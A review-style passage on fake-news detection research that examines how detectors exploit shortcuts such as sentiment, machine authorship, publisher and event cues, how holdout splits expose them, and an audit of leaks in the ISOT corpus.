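Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, applied the same design to sentiment. They started from an earlier finding that fake news tends to be negative and true news positive. A language model therefore rewrote the real test articles to sound negative and the fakes to sound positive, with instructions to keep the facts. The PolitiFact test has 90 articles and the GossipCop test 1,584, half of them fake in each case. The macro F1 scores were:

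| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (prompted) | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

The scores of SheepDog, a detector that Wu and colleagues trained to withstand changes of style, fell at most about half as much as RoBERTa's. The prompted models' scores fell least, but on GossipCop they were already close to chance on the original articles. The scores come from a single run of the rewriting.

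To find out which tone causes the trouble, Tahmasebi and colleagues produced a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every article and counted how Llama's answers changed. Adding up their counts for GossipCop gives the following:

| Version | Real articles flagged as fake (%) | Fakes flagged as fake (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 34 | 56.8 |
| Positive | 51 | 55 | 52.3 |
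| Negative | 54 | 64 | 54.7 |
| Neutral | 20 | 25 | 52.5 |

Llama labeled more than half of the positive and negative articles as fake, but fewer than a quarter of the neutral ones. The researchers had expected it to associate negative articles with fake news and positive ones with real news. They suggest that news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news uses emotion of either kind to persuade. Traces of machine writing are unlikely to explain the difference, since the same process produced all three versions.

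A further check supports this. The language model rewrote the positive and negative versions of the PolitiFact articles again, this time to sound neutral. Llama's F1 on these texts was within about 2 points of its score on the articles neutralized directly, so its performance depended much more on the final tone than on the extra round of rewriting.

The GossipCop counts also show that the fall in the main experiment came entirely from the real articles. Positive wording raised the share of fakes that Llama detected from 34 to 55 percent, so a forger who followed the original hypothesis would have had more fakes detected. Neutral wording lowered that share to 25 percent.

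For this one model, the counts also provide the missing control. Llama was right 50.4 percent of the time when real articles were negative and fakes were positive, and 56.6 percent with the tones swapped, almost the same as on the originals. The 6-point difference must come from how tone is paired with the label, because a machine rewrote every article in both sets. The same calculation is less reliable for PolitiFact, where the counts imply an F1 of about 63 on the reversed set but the paper reports 67.7.

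Tahmasebi and colleagues go further and say that state-of-the-art detectors in general are biased toward judging neutral news real. Their results for trained detectors are mixed. On the neutral versions, SheepDog flagged 93 percent of the real GossipCop articles as fake. It also flagged 31 percent of the real PolitiFact articles, compared with 9 percent when it was given the original versions. DeBERTa flagged 45 percent of the real GossipCop articles and missed only 13 percent of the fakes, but on PolitiFact it leaned toward "real" and missed about 60 percent of the fakes.

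The claim fits the two prompted models better. Qwen labelled 99 percent of the neutral real articles in GossipCop "real", but it also labelled 96 percent of the neutral fakes "real". Llama already answered "real" for 73 percent of the original GossipCop articles, so the main effect of tone on Llama is that emotional wording makes it answer "fake".

### Whether the facts survived

A misinformation expert compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the language model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. With only ten articles per tone, even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent.

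These errors matter for the main experiment, which used negative versions of real articles. If three in ten of those articles contain an invented quotation, the label "real" is doubtful for 15 percent of the test set, and a perfect fact-checker would score only about 85 percent. RoBERTa lost 21.5 points on PolitiFact, more than these errors could explain, but they could explain SheepDog's loss of 11.5 points. The actual effect is probably much smaller, though, because a detector that reads only the article is unlikely to notice an altered quotation.

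Automatic checks allow larger samples but are less reliable. Llama agreed with the expert on whether the facts had changed at a kappa of 0.66, and Tahmasebi and colleagues consider it not yet good enough to replace human judges. For the rewritten articles they used in training, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim of each version and check whether the other version implied it. This check can miss an altered quotation that leaves the central claim intact, and it used the same model that had written those versions.

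### When a machine writes both the true and the false text

Machine authorship can itself be a surface feature that predicts the label. Early work on machine-generated fake news often treated every machine-written article as fake, so a detector only had to recognize machine-written text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) removed this shortcut in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* by having a language model write both the true and the false texts.

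They gave Grover, a model built to generate and detect news articles, CNN stories and a question about each, and Grover added a one-sentence answer to each story. Human annotators discarded the nonsensical answers, 29 percent of the total, and labelled the rest true or false. The researchers then fine-tuned Grover's detector on some of these articles and tested it on others. All the answers were machine-written, so authorship carried no information about whether an answer was true. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector can do without that cue, but not how far a detector trained on ordinary data relies on it.

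The detector told true answers from false ones with 71 percent accuracy. Part of that accuracy came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. A simple classifier given only the length reached 56 percent, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent on false answers of up to ten words. Accuracy rose to 83 percent when the true answers were instead passages that people had copied from the articles, so that authorship matched the label again. In another test, GPT-2 wrote only the last sentence of a *New York Times* article, and the detector recognized the addition with 95 percent accuracy, well above the 71 percent it reached when judging whether machine-written answers were true.

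A person who did the same task as the detector had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another person, who could look things up, reached 0.84, so the task was hard largely because evidence was missing.

Schuster and colleagues also made fakes by adding and deleting the words "not" and "no" in *New York Times* articles, which barely affects style. The detector was right 53 percent of the time when an article had two such edits and 65 percent when it had ten. Some of the labels are questionable, however, because the added negation changed the meaning in only 60 percent of the two-edit articles that human readers misjudged.

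### Four cells of authorship and truth

Two later studies used ChatGPT. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real news written by humans and fake news written by both humans and ChatGPT. On GossipCop, the large version of RoBERTa correctly classified 99.9 percent of ChatGPT's fakes and 81 percent of the human-written real articles. But it classified only 24 percent of real articles as real after ChatGPT had paraphrased them.

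The training set accounts for much of the result, so the prejudice against machine-written text may be less general than the title suggests. Every machine-written article in the training set was fake, compared with a third of the human-written ones. The researchers had added the machine-written fakes themselves, so the experiment is closer to planting a shortcut than to finding one in ordinary data.

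Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, varied that pairing. Crossing author with truth gives four cells. They made the real training articles all human-written, half and half, or all machine-written. For each choice, they raised the machine-written share of the fakes from 0 to 100 percent in four steps. Every detector then faced all four cells in the test. The table rearranges their GossipCop results for RoBERTa-large by which cells the training set lacked, and gives the accuracy in each cell in percent:

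| Missing from training | Human real | Machine real | Human fake | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| Human real | 23.3 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| Machine real | 80.7 | 19.5 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
| Human fake | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| Machine fake | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| Machine real and human fake | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Human real and machine fake | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
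| Both machine cells | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Both human cells | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

Whenever one cell was missing from the training set, the detector classified only 19 to 26 percent of the articles in that cell correctly. The direction of the bias depends on the training set. For example, the detector flags machine-written real news as fake if all the machine-written training articles were fake, but accepts machine-written fakes if they were all real.

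In two rows, author and label are perfectly paired. When all the real training articles were human-written and all the fakes machine-written, average accuracy was 98.7 percent in the cells that matched this pairing and 16.0 percent in the cells that reversed it, a gap of 83 points. When the training pairing was reversed, the gap was 77 points. The control, trained on all four cells, had a gap of about 2 points in favor of the machine-written real articles and human-written fakes. Unlike Wan and colleagues' re-splits, this design gives a separate result for every cell, so a general bias toward one answer can't be mistaken for a shortcut.

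Replacing a third of the human-written fakes with machine-written ones, in an otherwise human-written training set, was enough to teach the detector to label machine-written text as fake. Its accuracy on machine-written real news dropped from 79.9 to 21.5 percent. Accuracy on human-written fakes rose slightly, from 77.9 to 80.4 percent, so the detector was still separating real from fake among human-written articles. Accuracy fell less for other detectors. When half the fakes in training were machine-written and none of the real news was, the ten detectors classified between 19 and 55 percent of the machine-written real articles as real.

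Besides authorship, the cells differed in how ChatGPT produced its texts. It paraphrased complete articles to make the real ones, but wrote the fakes from a headline and a short description. These fakes were shorter and more uniform in length than the other articles. One that Su, Zhuo and colleagues print begins "In a shocking move". A detector that appears to recognize falsehood may therefore be recognizing how ChatGPT produced the text. The last row of the table fits this explanation. After training on machine-written articles alone, RoBERTa caught 99.5 percent of the machine-written fakes but only 43.7 percent of the human-written ones.

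Authorship is much less useful to human readers as a shortcut. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 44.6 percent of truthful AI-written items and 58.6 percent of false ones, which is not far from guessing. They were better at judging whether the items were true, and were right about 65.8 percent of the truthful ones and 75.1 percent of the false ones.

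### Does machine rewriting lower scores by itself?

Su, Cardie and Nakov trained ten detectors on human-written articles alone, so the detectors could not learn to associate machine writing with either label. They then tested the detectors on real GossipCop articles, both in the original and as paraphrased by ChatGPT. The effect of paraphrasing on accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 6.1, with an average close to zero. It is therefore hard to attribute RoBERTa's 16-point loss on GossipCop, when Tahmasebi and colleagues reversed sentiment, to machine rewriting alone. However, a different language model might leave stronger traces.

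This comparison covers only real news, because ChatGPT's fakes were new articles, not paraphrases. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, studied paraphrased fakes and found that detectors had more trouble with them than with human-written text. This finding needn't contradict the near-perfect scores on ChatGPT's fakes, because a paraphrase of an existing fake may not share the features of an article that ChatGPT invented from a headline, and the detectors with near-perfect scores had seen such articles in training.

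Das and Dodge used LIME, a method for estimating which words influenced a prediction, and identified a shift in sentiment as a possible reason for the failures. Some of the paraphrases had shifted in sentiment even though their BERTScores, a common measure of similarity in meaning, were high, so an instruction only to paraphrase can evidently change tone too. Su, Zhuo and colleagues relied partly on a similar measure, which averaged 0.95 out of 1 for their paraphrased real news. Such a score can miss a change in the indicator being studied, so a control paraphrase needs a separate sentiment check before researchers treat it as neutral.

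## Holding out whole publishers, events, topics and periods

Researchers cannot always reverse the link between a surface feature and a label. When labels come from publisher ratings, for example, all of a publisher's articles have the same label, so regrouping the texts won't produce any exceptions. Researchers can instead keep some publishers out of training. A holdout split puts all the texts from a group, such as one publisher or one event, in either the training set or the test set. The test texts stay as their authors wrote them, so researchers don't need to check whether a language model changed the facts.

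### Why a shortcut should fall to chance

Suppose a detector has learned to recognize the publishers in its training set and remembers the label of each. Faced with a new publisher, it gives the label of whichever known publisher the article most resembles. Let e now stand for that suggested label. If the resemblance has nothing to do with truth, e matches the true label half the time in a balanced test, so q = 0.5. A detector that always follows e has an A_agree of 100 percent and an A_conflict of 0, and by the accuracy identity

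accuracy = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 percent.

In a full reversal, where q = 0, the same detector would score 0. With four equally common labels, as in some rumor datasets, chance is 25 percent.

This makes a holdout test less sensitive than a reversal. With p = 0.9 and a gap of 20 points, a full reversal lowers the score by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, while a holdout lowers it by only 0.4 × 20 = 8. But a holdout is closer to ordinary use, where a detector is applied to unfamiliar publishers and nobody has reversed the cues it relies on.

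The value q = 0.5 is an average across splits. If a split has 20 new publishers of equal size, each with one label, and the detector gives all of a publisher's articles the same answer, q varies across splits with a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or 11 percentage points. A pure shortcut could therefore easily score 40 or 60 percent on a single split. A holdout also disables only the cues that belong to the groups held out. If new tabloids write like the old ones, q stays above 0.5 for tabloid style, so that shortcut still works.

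A holdout also does not change what the detector learns. Splitting by source only prevents knowledge of the training sources from raising the test score. *TRACE* (2025), which describes a system for rating the reliability of web content, keeps each source on one side of the split and says this ensures that the model learns from content rather than from its knowledge of sources, but the training set still rewards the model for recognizing the sources in it.

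### New events

Wu and Hooi ran the test on the rumor datasets they had criticized for being collected by keyword. Twitter15 has 1,490 posts about 298 events, Twitter16 has 818 posts about 182 events, and their balanced sample of Pheme has 973 posts about nine events. Each post is labeled as a true rumor, a false rumor, an unverified rumor or not a rumor. The four classes are roughly equal in size, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

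Events with more than five posts that share keywords supply over 70 percent of both Twitter datasets, so a random split scatters most of the keywords, and the verdicts tied to them, across training and test. To prevent this, Wu and Hooi used the event numbers published with the datasets and put no event in both sets. They set aside a tenth of the posts for validation and divided the rest three to one between training and test. They then compared eight leading models, four based on propagation and four on pretrained encoders such as BERT, averaging each over 20 runs:

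| Dataset | Events mixed, accuracy (%) | Events separated, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0 to 89.2 | 30.5 to 42.8 |
| Twitter16 | 72.7 to 90.2 | 28.8 to 44.3 |
| Pheme | 58.3 to 69.2 | 37.3 to 43.4 |

Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on the Twitter datasets and by more than 20 on Pheme. Every model's accuracy stayed above 25 percent, as expected if a cue stops helping but does not become misleading.

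With the event cues removed, a very simple model beat all eight leading models on Twitter15 and Twitter16. The model, Wu and Hooi's MeanText, averages the word counts of a post and its replies and passes them to a small neural network. The replies helped on Twitter15, where MeanText scored 48.7 percent and a version that read only the post scored 33.8 percent. On Pheme, the post-only version did better, scoring 42.8 percent, just behind the best of the eight, while MeanText scored 32.6 percent.

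Annotators labelled each Pheme post separately, and Wu and Hooi suggest that the models scored lower on Pheme's mixed split because its labels are tied less directly to events. That would also explain the smaller fall. However, the five largest events supply 96 percent of the Pheme posts, so a test set of about 220 posts can hold little more than one of them. The Pheme scores therefore depend heavily on which event is in the test set. Twitter15 has a milder form of the problem, because the 80 posts about Paul Walker would fill nearly a quarter of its test set.

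Separating the events left another shortcut in place. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on only the number of replies and reposts each post received and the time span over which they arrived. Without using any text, this classifier scored 44.2 percent on Twitter15 and 55.6 percent on Twitter16, more than any of the eight models. On Pheme, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9 percent, about chance. In the merged Twitter collections, the link between speed of spread and label holds across events, so a score above chance on new events can still come from a shortcut.

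Wu and Hooi also trained models on one Twitter dataset and tested them on the other after removing shared events. This lowered performance little beyond what holding out events within one dataset had done. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 40.7 percent on Twitter16 after training on Twitter15, compared with 38.0 after training on other Twitter16 events. BiGCN, which uses the graph of replies and reposts, fell from 44.3 to 36.8 percent. Wu and Hooi went on to propose a remedy called Publisher Style Aggregation.

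### New publishers

Zhou and colleagues did the same for publishers with the 2018 edition of NELA, in which each article carries its website's rating. They balanced the articles so that guessing scores 50 percent, then compared a random split of articles with five random splits of websites. They also kept the random split of articles but shuffled the labels among the websites, so that a label no longer said anything about reliability and a detector could succeed only by recognizing the site. The accuracies, with standard deviations over the five website splits, were:

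| Detector and input | Random split (%) | New websites (%) | Random split, shuffled site labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5 | 67.2 ± 4.1 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2 | 70.4 ± 4.3 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 ± 11.9 | 95.0 |

In the shuffled-label control, RoBERTa scored 95 percent on meaningless labels, so it could identify the websites almost perfectly from title and text. On new websites, the same detector would have averaged 50 percent, because no rule can predict an arbitrary label.

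Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models bypass the real task and memorize the sites. The experiment shows that memorizing alone could reach nearly 97 percent, but RoBERTa trained on the true labels also learned something that applied to new sites. It was right about 80 percent of the time on websites it had never seen, 30 points above chance. Testing on unseen sites doesn't show whether it learned to recognize reliability or a style that unreliable sites share.

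The result for full articles ranged from below 60 percent on one split to above 90 percent on another. A detector's results would vary about as much if, for each of 11 equally large websites, it had an 80 percent chance of classifying every article correctly and otherwise got them all wrong. The number of websites therefore limits the test's precision, even though the test contains many articles.

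Zhou and colleagues tested whether similarity between sites could explain why RoBERTa classified some new websites better than others. For each new website, they divided its distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. On all four distance measures, this ratio was at least about twice as high for the ten websites RoBERTa classified best as for the ten it classified worst. This fits the idea that the detector classifies a site by its resemblance to training sites. But they measured distance in RoBERTa's internal representation, which training had shaped to separate the two labels, so correctly classified sites would tend to lie near others with the same label even if that idea were wrong.

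Labeling each website with the most common prediction for its articles raised the score to 85.1 percent with full articles and 87.8 percent with titles alone. The gain is smaller than it looks because the labels were balanced across articles but not across websites, so always choosing the more common label would be right for 69.3 percent of websites. Websites with fewer than 100 articles were harder to classify, which is a drawback for checking newly launched sites because they have few articles.

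New dates affected accuracy much less than new sites did. When Zhou and colleagues trained detectors on 2018 articles and tested them on each month of 2019, accuracy showed no clear relation to the length of the gap. They had expected dates to matter because more than 60 sources published articles on the trade accord between the United States, Canada and Mexico within two days, and a detector might remember the story. They still recommend separating training and test articles by date, because a stronger model might memorize events and a longer gap or a major event could change the result.

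A simpler check doesn't require holding out whole publishers, events, topics or periods. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FakeNewsNet headlines and listed the words with the most weight. The top five were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards" for reliable news, and "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer" for unreliable news. This model was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a BERT-based detector that also used the article text. On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, a word-count model scored 86.9 percent and the published BERT models scored 86.4 percent. By this check, both datasets are probably biased.

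Based on these results, they recommend that dataset builders collect articles directly from a wide range of outlets, topics and dates, label articles individually where possible, and publish splits in which neither sources nor dates overlap. They advise developers to test detectors on several datasets and on sources with few articles.

### Six kinds of holdout in one collection

Verhoeven and colleagues built a benchmark, misinfo-general, to compare how the same detector performs under several kinds of holdout. They cleaned the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They labelled each article based on its publisher's rating by Media Bias/Fact Check. They also removed duplicates and masked places where a publisher names itself.

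They made the holdouts as follows:

- **Time:** training on one year and testing on the others, using only publishers that appear in the training year.
- **Event:** keeping out every article with a keyword related to Covid-19.
- **Topic:** grouping the articles automatically into ten topics and keeping out the smallest, up to about a fifth of the articles.
- **Publisher:** keeping out the publishers with the fewest articles, again up to about a fifth, in the same proportions of political leaning.
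- **Political bias:** keeping out all left-leaning or all right-leaning publishers, and training on the other side and the center.
- **Misinformation type:** keeping out either "questionable sources", which the rating site defines by extreme bias or propaganda, or publishers of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The restriction on the first split separates the effect of time from the effect of publisher. Without it, a drop in performance on data from a later year could come from outlets that were new to the collection that year.

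Verhoeven and colleagues score the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and TN are the numbers of correctly labelled unreliable and reliable articles, FP the number of reliable articles flagged as unreliable and FN the number of unreliable ones missed, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector 1. They trained DeBERTa's classifier and its input layer but left the rest of the encoder unchanged. The results were:

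| Held out | MCC on articles like those in training | MCC on held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Time | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event (Covid-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

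Holding out whole classes of publisher from training hurt detectors' performance the most. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable sources imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites write about their own subjects and are easier to spot.

The pandemic made no difference to the detector's performance, although it brought many new words into the news. The same publishers wrote about Covid-19 and about everything else, so the detector could use what it had learned about them. In Wu and Hooi's Twitter datasets, performance fell drastically on new events, plausibly because labels there are assigned by event, whereas in NELA they are assigned by publisher. Zhou and colleagues found a large fall on new websites and none on new dates, which also fits this explanation. In ISOT, where the real articles come from one news agency, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* similarly reports almost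 no loss on later articles but a large one when topics and sources change.

The drop in scores over time is probably not due to aging either. A detector trained on 2019 data scored 0.44 on that year, 0.40 on 2022 and 0.26 on 2017, so its score fell more going back two years than going forward three. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect differences between the yearly collections. Scores are higher between years whose publishers overlap more, and the 2017 collection overlaps least with the later ones.

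Two of the largest falls involve a change in the label prior, the share of articles that are unreliable. From 2020 to 2022, about 19 percent of the articles came from questionable sources and about 71 percent from reliable publishers. A test set with all of the questionable articles and a fifth of the reliable ones is 57 percent unreliable, compared with about 14 percent for the remaining articles. The published F1 scores are consistent with these shares, and they imply a similar jump for right-leaning publishers, from roughly 13 to 60 percent. But Verhoeven and colleagues describe the class proportions as about the same in every split.

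MCC depends on the label prior, though less than F1 does. If the detector's error rate for each class had stayed the same, the new label proportions alone would have lowered its MCC by about 0.08 in both cases, so most of the fall has another cause. By the same rough calculation, the detector caught nearly half of the unreliable articles from left-leaning and centrist publishers, but only about 15 percent of those from right-leaning publishers.

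### Why new publishers did less harm here

The publisher split lowered MCC by only about 0.1, which is small compared with Zhou and colleagues' figures. One explanation is that the training data covered many publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the most prolific publisher in each rating category, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The gap between familiar and new publishers rose from 0.1 to 0.5, then shrank as they added the second and third most prolific. A dataset that takes its real news from one or two outlets may therefore hide a much larger drop on new publishers.

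Another explanation is that the publishers were hard to recognize. The same kind of detector reached an MCC of only 0.18 when trained to identify an article's publisher instead of its reliability. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that recognizing publishers can't fully account for how well the detector predicts reliability. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa sorted websites by arbitrary labels almost without error, but that task has two possible answers instead of hundreds, and training could adjust RoBERTa's whole encoder. Shuffling the publishers' labels in misinfo-general would allow a fairer comparison.

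The labels describe publishers rather than articles, however the data is split. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from a range of publisher types and judged 30 likely or certain to be non-credible. Of those 30, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy sources. Many of the remaining articles from such publishers look unobjectionable on their own, so a perfect judge of individual articles would also do badly on this benchmark.

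### New languages and datasets

*When Benchmarks Mislead*, a recent study of Urdu news, gives an unusually clear example of a detector's accuracy falling to chance when a shortcut stops working. In the Ax-to-Grind dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, another Urdu dataset, both classes average 160 to 170 words. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, scored an F1 of 0.929 when trained and tested on a random split of Ax-to-Grind. When it was trained on Ax-to-Grind and tested on Notri-Fact, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles "fake". Half of those articles are fake, so its accuracy was about 50 percent.

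The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for training on Ax-to-Grind and testing on Notri-Fact, but a model that gives nearly the same answer every time scores about 0.33 on balanced data. The reported figure is consistent with the F1 of the real class alone. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind gave 0.771.

The lopsided result suggests that the detector relied on length, because length was a cue to the label in only one of the training sets. But the datasets also differ in subject, which could also explain the result. The most frequent words in one concern world politics, while those in the other include "cricket" and "film". A direct test would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words. If the detector relied on length, it should start classifying them as real.

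Results are even harder to interpret when the language also changes. *MANTIS* (2026) reports accuracies of 61.3 and 58.7 percent for two detectors trained on English GossipCop articles and tested, without further training, on Weibo21, a Chinese dataset. The paper acknowledges that language, domain and topic change together, so one can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from shortcuts learned on GossipCop.

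With large language models, researchers can't be sure that a publisher has been held out. Verhoeven and colleagues prompted two reasoning models from 2025 to judge 28,000 articles. DeepSeek Reasoner reached an MCC of 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, compared with 0.41 for fine-tuned detectors. The models' written reasoning often included prior knowledge about the reliability of publishers and people quoted in the articles. Verhoeven and colleagues expect the scores to overstate performance on unfamiliar news, because the pretraining data probably included coverage of the same events. Only text published after a model's training data ends is safely held out, and even that may come from publishers in the training data.

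### What else changes with the publisher

A fall on new publishers does not by itself identify a shortcut. New publishers also cover other topics, have a different share of fakes and may write articles that are harder to judge. Suppose accuracy in the two groups of cells changes from A_agree and A_conflict to A′_agree and A′_conflict while the agreement rate moves from p to q. The total fall is then

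(p − q)(A_agree − A_conflict) + q(A_agree − A′_agree) + (1 − q)(A_conflict − A′_conflict).

The first term is the performance lost by relying on the indicator. If the new articles were simply harder, the other two terms would remain even for a detector that ignored the indicator. The overall score gives only the sum of the three. In a reversed split, the researcher knows e for every text and can measure the gap directly, but in a holdout the shortcut has often not been identified and e is unknown.

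*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark from a neighboring field, shows how much can change at once when whole sources are held out. It tests detectors of malicious "skills", which are add-on instructions for AI agents, on three sources kept out of training. One source has 728 malicious skills and no harmless ones, another has 21 malicious and 455 harmless, and the third has 90 of each. A detector could label most of the test skills correctly just by telling the first two sources apart. The paper warns that skills from a new source also differ in how people built and documented them, and that balancing the labels does not remove those differences.

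Label rates can make a detector appear to fail dramatically on new sources. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate propaganda about the war in Ukraine from mainstream reporting. Their text-only version had an accuracy of 79.45 percent on a random split and 20.54 percent on new sources. The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100, and the F1 scores, 88.5 and 0, are those of a detector that calls every article propaganda in the first test and none in the second. Faye, Icard and colleagues conclude that the detector is not robust, but it had apparently learned nothing in either case. Their improved version, which adds genre, topic and persuasion techniques, scored 79.45 percent on new sources, no better than calling everything propaganda. Reporting the accuracy for each class, and the score of a constant answer next to each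 result, would have shown this.

Researchers can control for difficulty by scoring the same articles with two detectors, one trained on other articles from the same publisher and one not. Verhoeven and colleagues did this for the 2021 articles, training 15 detectors and leaving each publisher out of the training data for five of them. For most publishers, the detectors' average confidence in the correct label hardly changed. The clear drops were mostly among large reliable publishers, including the BBC and CBS News as well as tabloids such as *The Sun*. Training on a publisher may still help for legitimate reasons, such as exposure to the subjects it covers.

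Other controls keep the remaining axes fixed. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark of almost 16,000 claims taken from posts on X in five languages, separates older from newer claims within each combination of language and domain, so that a change of period doesn't also change the language. It also keeps all claims from one post on the same side of the split. Where researchers can't fix an axis, they can measure the overlap between test sets. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their publisher and topic tests shared up to a third more articles than chance would predict, and judged this too little to explain the similar results.

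The validation set also needs to come from publishers or events that are not in the training set, or model selection will favor detectors that remember the training publishers or events. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) avoids this on Pheme by using three events for training, three others for validation and the last three for the test. With only nine events, it would take several different splits to show how much the result depends on which events are in each set.

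A researcher can rule out publisher identity altogether by comparing true and false articles from the same publisher. Both classes then share the publisher's habits, so those habits can't separate them. This comparison requires labels for individual articles.

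## Auditing a single corpus: what 99 percent accuracy measures

The ISOT "Fake and Real News" corpus doesn't allow such a comparison, because no publisher in it has both real and fake articles. All 21,417 real articles come from the Reuters news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Detectors trained on the corpus routinely score above 98 percent. Researchers still use it as a benchmark, for example in *Dac-Fake* (2025) and *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026).

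*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Yuvraj Verma, audits this corpus. Verma released the code, and the main part runs in about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, so the numbers are easy to check. Verma also ran the whole procedure with shuffled labels to catch programming errors, and it scored at chance.

Most of the audit uses linear detectors, such as logistic regression, that take single words and pairs of adjacent words as input. The best of four detectors had an F1 of 0.9905 on a random split, misclassifying 68 of 7,766 test articles.

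### Three leaks

Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other subjects for fakes. A detector given this field and none of the text had an F1 of 1.000, so if a study leaves the field in the input, a high score doesn't show that its detector can tell real articles from fakes by their text.

The agency's name is another leak, since it appears in 99.21 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fakes. The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fakes, so in a random split, 19.37 percent of the test articles are in the training set too.

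Verma measured the effect of these leaks with logistic regression, which had an F1 of 0.9935 when it read only titles and bodies. Removing the agency's name lowered this to 0.9886, removing duplicates lowered it to 0.9865, and doing both lowered it to 0.9814. The abstract attributes the fall from 0.9935 to 0.9814 to removing all three leaks, but the detector that scored 0.9935 already lacked the subject field. Removing the other two nearly triples the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.0065 to 0.0186. Even so, 0.98 is implausibly high for a program that cannot look anything up.

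### A cue spread over thousands of words

Verma tested whether a few telltale words explained the remaining score by removing the single words with the largest absolute weights from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 was 0.9758 without the top ten words, 0.9600 without the top hundred and 0.9263 without the top thousand.

Deletion does so little because many weak cues remain. Suppose a text has 100 independent cues, each of which points to the right label only 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 98 percent of the time, and still about 97 percent of the time after ten cues are removed. Real words are not independent, and some are much stronger cues than others, but the same principle applies. A news agency edits every article to the same conventions, so its habits slightly affect thousands of words.

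The deleted words fit this explanation. The strongest signs of a real article included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", all typical of agency copy. Signs of a fake included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from the way websites publish pictures. None of these terms indicates whether a story is true.

The cue is also easy to learn. Training on 543 articles, 2 percent of the total, was enough to reach an F1 of 0.9334, and headlines alone gave 0.9265. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms did slightly better than one of 175,406.

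Deletion shows only that the signal is widely spread, and a signal from topic could be too. The twenty strongest words include "obama", "hillary" and "republican" as well as "said" and "video". Verma therefore concludes that scores on ISOT measure how easily one can separate sources and topics.

### Prior-matched scoring, step by step

To test detectors on topics held out of training, Verma trained them on genuine political news and fake news from three subject categories, then tested them on genuine world news and fake news from the other three categories. The best linear detector's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. But the share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46.1 to 11.9 percent, and F1 depends on that share.

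Prior-matched scoring estimates what F1 would have been if the share had stayed at 46.1 percent. The steps are as follows, with counts calculated from the published rates:

1. Keep the detector's answers as they are, and keep all of the roughly 1,312 fakes in the test.
2. Work out how many real articles would make the fakes 46.1 percent of the total: 1,312 × 0.539 / 0.461, or about 1,534.
3. Draw that many at random from the 9,712 real articles and compute F1.
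4. Repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

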